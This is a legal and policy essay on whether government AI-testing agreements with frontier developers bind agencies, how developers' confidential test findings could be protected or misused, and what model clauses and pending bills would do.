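The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic could pass most of these tests. Each company gives the institute access to its models, and the institute provides expert testing in return. Whether the terms are definite enough depends on the clause. A court would struggle to decide whether a company had broken a promise of "access to major new models", but could much more easily decide whether NIST had broken the clause in its ARIA agreement that it "shall only use" certain material for a research project.

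The largest unknown is whether the parties intended to be legally bound. If the American texts declare that they are not legally binding, as the British ones do, a contract claim would almost certainly fail. One small sign that the parties expected some legal effect is that the memoranda, according to NIST's slides, waive the companies' terms of service. A waiver is of little use unless it has legal force. But a company can waive its own terms without entering into a contract, so this is weak evidence that the rest of the text is binding.

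A memorandum may also fail to bind NIST if the person who signed it had no authority to make contracts. Congress has given NIST a general power to contract, but that doesn't mean everyone who runs a NIST programme can use it. NIST does not seem to have published who signed the memoranda. When Total Medical Management sent its claim to the hospital's commander, he replied that he was not, and had never been, a contracting officer. The company had obtained the right approvals elsewhere, but a developer would do well to check the signatory's authority before it hands over a model.

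Under the Federal Circuit's reasoning in Total Medical Management, a court could refuse to enforce a promise to a developer that conflicts with federal law. For example, if CAISI promised to destroy every transcript immediately after a test, and the transcripts were federal records, the promise would conflict with the Federal Records Act. The developer couldn't plead ignorance, because the law treats published regulations as notice to everyone.

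A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) removes most of the doubt about whether the agreement is binding, and its statute also provides secrecy. Courts have treated CRADAs as contracts in several cases, and in the best-known dispute over a company's secrets, the government hardly contested that the CRADA was a contract.

### An agency that used a partner's secrets

That dispute led to *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008), probably the closest precedent for a quarrel over a testing agreement. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government, decided the case. Spectrum, a Florida company, had spent its own money improving a conveyor on which Air Force crews assemble bombs. It needed the Air Force's help to test its designs and hoped to sell the improved conveyor afterwards. In October 2000, the two signed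 a CRADA that allowed the Air Force to show Spectrum's proprietary information only to people who needed it for their duties under the agreement and had promised in writing to keep it confidential.

In late 2002 the Air Force decided to hold a competition for a new conveyor. It put two officials who had worked with Spectrum on the purchasing team, although equally skilled people were available. One of the two asked Spectrum for photographs without mentioning that they were for a briefing about the purchase. The engineer who wrote the specification had no experience with such systems. His supervisor told him "not to look at anything Spectrum had produced", but he attended briefings on Spectrum's work and learned that a modified version of the existing frame could carry 6,000 pounds, a fact Spectrum had paid to establish. In April 2003 the Air Force sent a draft specification to Spectrum's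 competitors, and one of them won the contract in August.

The court held that the Air Force had broken the agreement repeatedly. Some breaches took place entirely inside the Air Force, when officials passed Spectrum's information to purchasing staff who didn't need it for the joint research. This closely resembles the earlier example of an official who uses a developer's safeguard documents to design a purchasing trial. The contract prohibited this internal sharing, though the Trade Secrets Act probably wouldn't have.

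The judge didn't decide whether putting the same officials on both teams was in itself a breach, because they had also briefed their colleagues. An official who told nobody what she knew, but used it in her next job, might therefore not break a clause worded like Spectrum's. To cover that case, the agreement would have to limit use of the information as well as sharing.

The Air Force's lawyers also argued that much of the information was unprotected because Spectrum hadn't labelled it as proprietary. The court rejected this because an appendix to the agreement listed Spectrum's existing improvements individually, and because conversations and demonstrations can't be labelled. The judge added that he would have read any ambiguity against the Air Force, which had drafted the text. A developer could protect itself with a similar list of what it considers secret, such as the design of its classifiers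 and its record of known vulnerabilities.

Spectrum's agreement was less strict about new work. It let the Air Force use whatever Spectrum developed during the project for "government purposes", as long as the Air Force kept it confidential. A CRADA therefore does not guarantee a tight use restriction. The two sides also shared ownership of secrets they developed together and had to consult each other before publishing results, so a contract can cover what a project produces as well as what a company brings to it.

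The Court of Federal Claims ruled on damages in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States* (2011), more than six years after Spectrum sued. Spectrum's expert put the loss at no less than $1,721,373, and the government's expert put it at $477,008. The court awarded $1,211,754. It calculated what a buyer would have paid for Spectrum's secrets around the time of the breach, based on likely sales of new conveyors, a 15% profit margin and a 17% discount rate to reflect the risk. Because the court valued the secrets themselves, Spectrum didn't have to prove that it would have won the Air Force contract.

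### When a promise creates protected property

A company without a contract may still have a claim under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A trade secret can be property. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the dispute over pesticide data mentioned earlier. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its products.

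The justices asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data, which depended on the law in force at the time. The last column of the table compares each period with a type of testing agreement.

| Date of submission | What the pesticide statute provided | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? | Comparable testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing on how the EPA could use or disclose such data | No | One that doesn't mention use |
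| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not disclose a company's designated trade secrets, or use them for another applicant without consent | Yes | One that expressly limits use |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could use and disclose data on stated conditions | No, if it kept to the conditions | One that allows wide use |

The years after 1978 may be the most instructive for a developer. Monsanto argued that it had been forced to give up its rights in order to sell its products. The Supreme Court answered that a company can hardly claim a taking when it knows the conditions and submits its data in exchange for a benefit, provided the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A developer would have a weaker complaint than Monsanto did, because it can generally sell a model without sending it to CAISI. A developer that signs an agreement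 allowing CAISI to use findings to inform the rest of the government has accepted that use.

An express limit would strengthen the developer's position. But if the memorandum also disclaimed legal force, the government could argue that no sensible company would have relied on it.

The kind of use also matters. The court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors, and that this advantage disappears when others may use the secret. The EPA's use of Monsanto's data helped Monsanto's competitors. If an intelligence agency secretly used a jailbreak against a foreign target, no competitor would benefit, so the developer would find it harder to show that the government had taken something of value.

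### Findings that officials produce themselves

A more recent case suggests that the Constitution does little to protect test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* describes a drug company's claim against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Vanda had proposed standards for how quickly two of its drugs should dissolve. The FDA rejected them and used Vanda's data to suggest others, which Vanda adopted. Vanda alleged that the FDA later suggested the same standards to makers of generic versions.

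The Court of Federal Claims dismissed Vanda's claim that the FDA had broken an implied contract, and in January 2025 it rejected the takings claim. It reasoned that the government can't take "information generated by a federal agency". The standards also had little value as secrets, because competitors could work out in a laboratory roughly how fast the drugs dissolved.

An attack that CAISI's testers devise using a developer's documents resembles Vanda's standards, since officials created both from a company's confidential information. A developer could more easily show that the secret was valuable, though, because competitors can't test an unreleased model the way they can test a pill from a pharmacy. Vanda's appeal was still pending in late November 2026. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants to control test results will have to rely on a contract.

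### English law and the "honourable pledge"

English courts presume that businesses intend their agreements to be enforceable, but the parties can rebut that presumption with clear words. The classic example is *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), in which British paper manufacturers and their American distributor had signed what they called an honourable pledge and not a legal agreement. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the document was not a contract, but that each order the manufacturers had accepted from the distributor under it was.

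The British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclaim legal force just as clearly, so Google almost certainly couldn't sue under the procurement clause in its memorandum. But by the reasoning in *Rose and Frank*, a more specific arrangement could still be a contract, such as terms that UK AISI and a developer accept before the test of a particular model.

### The duty of confidence

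In England, the law of confidence can protect a developer's secrets even without a contract. The standard statement of this law comes from *Coco v A. N. Clark (Engineers)* (1969). Marco Coco had designed a moped and shown his plans to Clark, an engineering company that he hoped would manufacture it. The talks broke down before they signed anything, and Clark then made its own moped with a similar engine.

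The judge, Robert Megarry, set out three requirements for a claim:

- The information must be confidential in nature.
- The recipient must have received it in circumstances that create a duty of confidence, for example because any reasonable person would have realised that it was a secret.
- The recipient must have used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who supplied it. Megarry left open whether detriment is always necessary.

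The third requirement is unauthorised use, so a recipient can break the duty without telling anyone the secret. Two years earlier, the Court of Appeal had held a company liable for unconsciously using an inventor's idea for a carpet grip. Coco failed to get an order stopping Clark's sales because he hadn't shown that enough of the engine's design was secret.

Megarry also thought that a company which receives information for a joint business purpose will find it hard to deny that it was confidential. Testing fits this description. When OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse, both sides must have understood that it was secret and was for testing. If officials then used the guidance to choose between suppliers, OpenAI could claim a breach of confidence even if nobody outside the department had seen it. The disclaimer in OpenAI's memorandum would probably not defeat the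 claim, since the duty comes from the circumstances, not the memorandum.

Although the memorandum has no legal force, it could help the government in a court case, because the court would have to decide which uses OpenAI had permitted. The memorandum mentions work to deepen knowledge across government about what models can do, and officials could cite that as evidence that OpenAI had agreed to briefings for other departments.

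The duty of confidence also has limits when the recipient is a public body. In *In re Smith Kline & French Laboratories* (1990), the House of Lords allowed the medicines regulator to use one company's confidential data when it assessed other companies' versions of the same drug. The regulator needed the data to carry out its duties under the Medicines Act. UK AISI has no such statute. If Parliament gives it one, as ministers once planned, the wording could let officials use developers' secrets in more ways.

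It is less clear whether the duty covers an attack that UK AISI's own testers discover. The developer did not tell them about the attack, but could argue that they found it only because they had confidential access to the model. English courts do not seem to have decided such a case.

American companies can sue each other for misusing trade secrets, but suing the federal government is harder. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear most claims outside contract and property law, so Spectrum had to reframe its trade secrets claim as a breach of contract.

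### Who could sue, and for what?

Only the developer would normally have a claim over the misuse of its secrets. Customers whose systems are at risk from an unrepaired flaw are not parties to the agreement. Congress allows the Court of Federal Claims to award money for certain claims against the government. The United States is the only possible defendant in that court, as the law firm Dorsey (2025) explains, so the developer couldn't sue the responsible official there.

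A developer would often prefer a court order stopping the agency, but such orders are hard to get. In the pesticide case, the Supreme Court overturned an order that had blocked the EPA from using Monsanto's data, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. Since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), a company that learns of a planned disclosure has been able to ask an ordinary federal court to review whether it is lawful, but this doesn't help much against a use that nobody announces. In Britain, a court hearing an ordinary civil claim can't issue an injunction against the Crown, but it can declare the developer's rights, and the government would be expected to respect that.

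### How would a developer find out?

Spectrum had a good chance of noticing the breach because the Air Force sent the draft specification to both Spectrum and its competitors. The judge could trace how the information spread because slides from internal briefings survived. An official who remembers a weakness in a developer's filter and uses it to plan a purchase may leave no such record.

Officials can also break terms they have never read. The Air Force engineer testified that he didn't know what the CRADA required, and the court noted that nobody had briefed him. The risk is probably greater when the terms are secret, because other officials, members of Congress and journalists can't recognise a breach of an agreement they haven't seen.

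If an intelligence agency were involved, secrecy could prevent a trial. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute about a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets make it impossible to judge an apparently valid defence to a contract claim, the courts should not grant relief to either side. A developer might know that an agency had misused its information and still be unable to prove it in court.

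### What money could repair

A company that proves a breach must also prove its loss. The Court of Federal Claims requires that the government could reasonably have foreseen the damage, that the breach was a substantial cause of it, and that the company can prove the damage with reasonable certainty.

Several companies have proved that the government breached an agreement but recovered little or no money. D'Andrea Brothers, which had a CRADA with the military and sold food products under related trademarks, complained that the Marine Corps had publicly disparaged it. According to Crowell's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010), the court rejected the government's argument that damages were unavailable because the government had paid nothing under the agreement. In *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (2013), the Court of Federal Claims found that the government had broken its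 duty of good faith. But the company would have lost the money anyway, so it recovered only its legal costs. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States*, the government had broken an implied promise of secrecy by publishing a summary of a company's confidential technology in a trade publication, but the trial court found that the company had failed to prove any damages.

Courts also won't award damages to punish the government. The company 4DD licensed software to two federal departments on the condition that they make only one backup copy, and later sued over unauthorised copies. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit set aside some of 4DD's award, partly because it went beyond compensation, according to the National Law Review's *Book of Wisdom Has Limits* (2026).

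Compensation would work best for a frontier developer that lost a government contract, as Spectrum did, because a court can estimate what the contract was worth. If an agency leaked a jailbreak, the developer could claim the cost of fixing its safeguards, but it would struggle to show which customers had left because of the leak, and other attackers might have found the same method within weeks. If an agency secretly used the jailbreak to spy on a foreign user, the developer might have no measurable loss until the operation became public. Even an award as large as Spectrum's would be trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic, and several generations of models can become obsolete in the six years that Spectrum had to wait.

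### Leverage without a court

A developer's fastest remedy is to withdraw access, which it can do without going to court, though the government keeps whatever it already has. Even a binding agreement would not stop officials from using separate legal powers, such as export controls, against the company.

A company that withdraws also gives up the advantages of cooperating. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading developers join voluntary arrangements because they gain from them. They help write the rules and can present themselves as the government's trusted partners, which may keep smaller competitors out. If the Center for American Progress is right that the administration now controls when companies may release their most powerful models, the administration might also delay the company's next launch.

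The government also has something to lose, because CAISI depends on voluntary access. If it misused one developer's secrets, the others would have reason to share less with it. This pressure is probably stronger in Britain, where UK AISI is not backed by export controls and most of the leading developers are foreign.

Concern for reputation deters a breach only if people would learn about it, and a developer may not want them to. To accuse an agency of misusing a jailbreak, the company would have to admit that the jailbreak existed. It might also be reluctant to complain publicly while applying for government contracts. A developer would therefore probably complain in private, so the lack of public complaints is only weak evidence that the institutes have kept their promises.

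Renegotiation gives both sides a regular chance to object. OpenAI and Anthropic could have asked for tighter limits when CAISI reopened the 2024 memoranda, though it isn't publicly known whether they did. Renegotiation also creates a risk for the companies, because a new administration can stop following a promise it dislikes if the memorandum isn't binding. Under a contract, it would need the company's consent or might have to pay damages. Either way, the agreement should include a term that keeps limits on use in force after the agreement ends. The Air Force did most of the damage to Spectrum after Spectrum had delivered its final report on their joint work.

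### The "morally binding" accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept outside evaluations and have an independent committee of the board review their progress. The subtitle of *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

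"Morally binding" has no meaning in contract law. The accord would probably fail the American tests for a contract, because the government doesn't seem to have promised anything in return and a phrase such as "robust internal controls" is hard for a court to apply. CAISI's memoranda are more likely to qualify, since each side gives the other something specific. The accord covers only the companies' conduct, and in the published accounts it doesn't limit what the government may do with information about their models.

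A public promise can still have some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it might have a case against a developer that advertised its commitments while ignoring them. Duball noted that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Political pressure has been quicker. In December, Reuters reported that the White House had given the six companies until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. A developer that thought the government had broken a promise about test results could not impose a similar deadline on the White House.

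## Should testing agreements restrict use more tightly?

Testing agreements should probably restrict use more tightly, but they should do so by limiting what recipients may do with a finding, not by keeping it inside the institute. Many people may need a finding to protect themselves, while few need it to choose a supplier or break into a foreign network. An agreement can set different rules for these uses. It would still leave some gaps that only a statute could close, and others that would close only if the government received less information.

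### The case for tighter terms, and the objections

Because testing is voluntary, a cautious company can agree to a test and still share very little, for example by offering an ordinary account instead of an unprotected model. Supporters of tighter terms can argue that companies would share more if they trusted the recipient. Congress relied on similar reasoning in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A draft House bill would extend that law to 2035, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the law's liability protections as an incentive to share. Developers may soon have more reason for caution, because the Congressional Research Service expects that companies joining the reviews under Executive Order 14409 may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results.

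The evidence for this argument is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers unprotected models and confidential documents, apparently without insisting on strict use limits. UK AISI shares its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, yet developers have mostly kept giving it access. Transformer noted that the companies' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Use limits may therefore matter most for things a developer can withhold without anyone noticing, such as a list of unfixed weaknesses.

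A company could also use tight terms to hide a bad result. If the institute may use a finding only to help fix the problem, the company can object that publishing it is a forbidden use. This is a good reason to write separate terms on use and publication, so that an agreement can forbid officials from exploiting a weakness and still let them tell the public that it exists.

Test results can help attackers as well as defenders, and every extra copy makes a leak more likely. But defenders often need the results quickly. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent quickly because it ran the product itself, but if a model finds a flaw in hospital equipment, hundreds of hospitals may have to act, and asking the developer's permission to warn each one would delay the warnings. Restricting how the results may be used works better here than restricting them to a short list of recipients, because it lets the institute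 warn every hospital while requiring them to use the finding only for defence.

The government that receives a result may also change its aims, as the US institute's change of mission shows. If it dislikes a company, it could use a list of the product's weaknesses against that company in many ways. The administration fired director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, and Transformer reported that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was thought to be part of the reason.

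However, officials have to act on dangers they learn about. Suppose a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer plans to release it anyway. A term that prevented any agency from intervening would protect the company while leaving the public at risk. It would also give companies a perverse incentive to submit their most dangerous models, since the government could not use the results against them. The agreement therefore needs an exception for serious danger, but that exception needn't allow officials to use the same result when choosing a supplier.

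Finally, a limit that nobody can check may falsely reassure developers and lead them to share secrets they would otherwise have kept. In the United States, the job of checking would naturally fall to the inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counted 17 Senate-confirmed inspectors general whom President Trump had fired, and 28 offices without a confirmed head. Public Citizen estimates that staff in the inspectors general's offices has shrunk by about 12%. Both groups are critics of the administration, but their figures suggest that a developer should not rely on these offices alone. Even an unchecked limit has some value, because many officials will follow a rule if they know about it. The Air Force engineer in the Spectrum case did not know about the rule.

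### Model clauses

The clauses below are invented, and lawyers would need to make them longer. They define "test results" to include anything the institute's own staff discover, which NIST's ARIA agreement leaves almost unrestricted. The limits continue after the agreement ends, but they don't stop a regulator from obtaining the same facts through its own legal powers.

| Subject | Draft clause |
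|---|---|
| Purpose | Recipients may use the developer's material and the test results only to assess the model, to repair it or any other product at risk, and to defend people and systems. They may not use them to break into systems without the owner's permission, to choose suppliers or, outside an emergency, to regulate the developer. |
| Recipients | The institute may share test results only with the offices listed in the annex and with the maker of an affected product. Each must first accept these terms in writing. The institute may add an office after giving the developer five working days' notice. |
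| Retention | The institute will delete a working attack 90 days after the affected product has been repaired. If the law requires a copy, the institute will seal it and open it only to prove that it followed the rules. |
| Publication | The institute may publish its conclusions 90 days after reporting them to the developer. The developer may have trade secrets and details useful to attackers removed, but not the conclusions. |
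| Emergency | If the institute's director finds in writing that delay would endanger life or essential services, the institute may share a finding with anyone who can reduce the danger, and they may use it to do so. The director must tell the developer within 24 hours. The exception lasts 14 days. |
| Logging | Each recipient will record who opened a result, when and why. |
| Audit | Once a year, an auditor acceptable to both sides, with any necessary security clearance, will check the logs and report breaches to the developer and the legislature. |

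Written acceptance matters because the institute's signature may not commit another agency. It also ensures that somebody in each office has read the terms.

### One finding, from the test to a regulator's order

Suppose a tester at the US institute gives an unreleased model access to a type of controller that thousands of waterworks use to run their pumps. The model finds an unknown flaw and takes over the pumps. The tester has learned that the model can carry out a dangerous attack, and also that the controller has a flaw that would exist even if the model didn't.

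The institute stores the transcript, which includes the working attack. The logging clause requires it to record each time somebody opens the transcript. But the 90-day countdown to deletion doesn't start until the controllers have been repaired, which could take years, so the institute would keep its most dangerous records longest. A fixed deadline could be worse, since engineers may need the transcript to check the repair. The clauses also don't bind the developer, which may have its own copy of the attack if the test ran on its servers.

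The institute next tells the controller's manufacturer. The purpose clause allows this because it covers any product at risk. If the clause had allowed only repairs to the model, the institute would have needed the developer's permission to warn the manufacturer about a flaw in its own product. The manufacturer needs the details of the flaw but doesn't need to know which model found it. If the manufacturer refuses to sign the terms or does nothing, the director can use the emergency clause to warn the waterworks directly. Thousands of people would then know about the flaw before a repair was available.

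The NSA then asks for the attack. The institute may share it with the NSA's defensive staff to protect military bases that use the controller, once those staff are listed in the annex and have accepted the terms. The purpose clause forbids sharing it to help the agency break into foreign waterworks.

That prohibition would be hard to enforce. NSA staff may have attended the test through the TRAINS taskforce, and just knowing that the controller has a flaw would tell them where to look. If the agency also had the model for 30 days under Executive Order 14409, it could repeat the test itself. Any limits that the order's framework places on use are secret. To detect a breach, the auditor would need records of a classified operation, which the agency would probably refuse to share.

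British waterworks use the same controller, so the institute also wants to tell UK AISI. It may do so if the annex lists UK AISI, but UK AISI could not then pass the finding to the National Cyber Security Centre unless the annex listed the centre too. A good annex would therefore list the bodies that defend each country's systems as well as the testers. Enforcement is harder once the finding is abroad, because the auditor would need British cooperation to inspect the logs. The English law of confidence might not help the developer either, since a flaw in another company's controller isn't obviously the developer's secret.

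Finally, the Commerce Department wants to stop the developer from releasing the model until the waterworks have repaired their controllers, and it cites the test in its order. The purpose clause forbids this use of the test outside an emergency. The institute's director could reasonably declare an emergency, because releasing the model would help many more people attack unrepaired waterworks. The declaration would give the department 14 days to gather its own evidence.

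However, the institute is part of the Commerce Department, so whoever decides whether there is an emergency works for the department that wants the order. The department could also act on the finding without citing it. If its order were as vague as its June letter to Anthropic, the developer would have little proof that officials had used a test result. The clause restricts only the regulation of the developer, so it would not prevent an order telling waterworks to disconnect their controllers.

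### Bills that would put limits into law

A statute could bind agencies that never signed the agreement. The House Science Committee says it approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. The bill would give the US institute a legal basis. It would also rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). None of the bills discussed here seems to have become law.

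The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text the committee took up, would restrict how governments use information that a company gives the center. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity" of that company related to the information, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent.

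The restriction covers only regulation, so it wouldn't stop an intelligence agency from using a company's information in an operation or a purchasing office from using it to compare suppliers. It also has no exception for emergencies. It protects only information the company provides, so in the waterworks case the Commerce Department could argue that the ban didn't apply because the institute's tester had discovered the attack. The center's director could share information with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. The director could also decide whether to publish evaluations, so the bill wouldn't have prevented the administration from halting publication.

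The whole section would expire five years after enactment. Unless Congress renewed it, the limit on use would lapse while the government still held the information.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced in February 2026, would instead limit who can see a developer's information. Only the company and the center could see material the company considers confidential, though the center could give other agencies and the public aggregated information that doesn't identify its source. This would do more than the House bill to keep a developer's documents from the NSA, but the center's officials could still use them for any of the center's tasks. One task would be to produce resources that help agencies run their own evaluations, so staff could draw on a developer's secrets when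 they advise a purchasing office. The bill would also let the company decide what counts as confidential, which would make it easier to hide embarrassing material.

A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has the same ban on regulatory use as H.R. 9363, but it would also require large developers to hire auditors licensed by the center. The center could refer problems in the audit reports to the attorney general and other regulators. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office.

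Regulators might therefore be unable to act on a weakness that a company revealed in a voluntary test, but able to penalise the company if an auditor reported the same weakness. This distinction is defensible, since it encourages voluntary testing without making companies immune from enforcement. However, the ban covers information from any "covered entity", defined broadly enough to include organisations that evaluate models, so a company might argue that it also covers auditors' reports. Transformer wrote that a provision overriding state laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, though its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

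Other bills would expand the government's use of models and results. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner that would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release. Companies that didn't comply would be fined at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. Developers could no longer withhold access to negotiate terms, so any limit on the NSA's use of the weights would have to come from Congress or the government's own rules.

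A separate Senate bill would create a testing programme at the Energy Department, partly to give Congress data and lessons for federal oversight of AI, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Energy*. A ban on using the test results for regulation would fit badly with that aim. Congress could still bar officials from using them for purchasing or intelligence operations.

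### Independent assessors

In her October 2026 article for the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu proposed adding outside assessors to the reviews under Executive Order 14409. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations. These centers do research for the government under long-term agreements and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

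Outside assessors could catch mistakes and make it harder for the NSA to designate a model for the wrong reasons. They wouldn't by themselves limit what the agency does with a model or a finding, and involving them would give another organisation access to the developer's secrets. They are less independent of the government than of the companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, each center must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it, and one expected benefit is that it can respond rapidly to that agency's needs. A center that works for the Defense Department would be working for the NSA's parent department.

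The arrangement could restrict use if the assessor kept the transcripts and sent the agency only a conclusion, such as whether the model had passed the threshold. Liu doesn't propose this. In the waterworks case, the assessor could itself warn the manufacturer and tell the NSA only that the model was covered. The NSA's defensive staff might reasonably complain that they needed the details too.

The Federation of American Scientists has also published plans that would widen the use of test results. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged institute, CAISI+, with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. Its director could send urgent warnings directly to the president and the National Security Council and contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing. Dangerous findings would reach decision-makers quickly and through a known route,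 which is better than informal reporting, but test results would also become a regular part of national security policy.

The plan also includes a highly secure computing facility, disconnected from outside networks, where the institute could run a developer's model. That would help prevent theft, but the developer could no longer switch the model off if officials misused it.

Another plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a federally funded center to evaluate models for the Commerce Department. The center would also provide technical expertise for the department's work on exports, so it would need an internal rule on whether staff could use a developer's test results for that work.

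### Tests that expose less

The government can't put a secret to another use if it never receives it. In March 2026 the US institute signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data without handing it over. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organisations will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential.

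OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets a tester send code to a computer that the data's owner controls. The owner approves the code, runs it and returns only the result. A developer could use a similar arrangement to have a model tested without giving the institute a copy of the model or any user data. More elaborate methods can also protect the tester's questions, which matters if they contain secrets about weapons.

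Giving the institute less material would reduce the need for promises about retention and onward sharing, but it wouldn't limit what officials do with the test results. A score showing that a model is good at hacking could still influence an export order, even if the tester never saw the model's weights.

The method is also better suited to fixed tests than to attacks on safeguards. NIST suggests, for example, that the research could be used to measure AI's effects on workers' productivity. Testers who look for jailbreaks have to improvise, often using the developer's confidential documents. In the waterworks case, a restricted test might reveal only that the model had taken over the pumps. The institute would know that the controller was vulnerable, but it would have to ask the developer for the transcript before it could tell the manufacturer what to fix.
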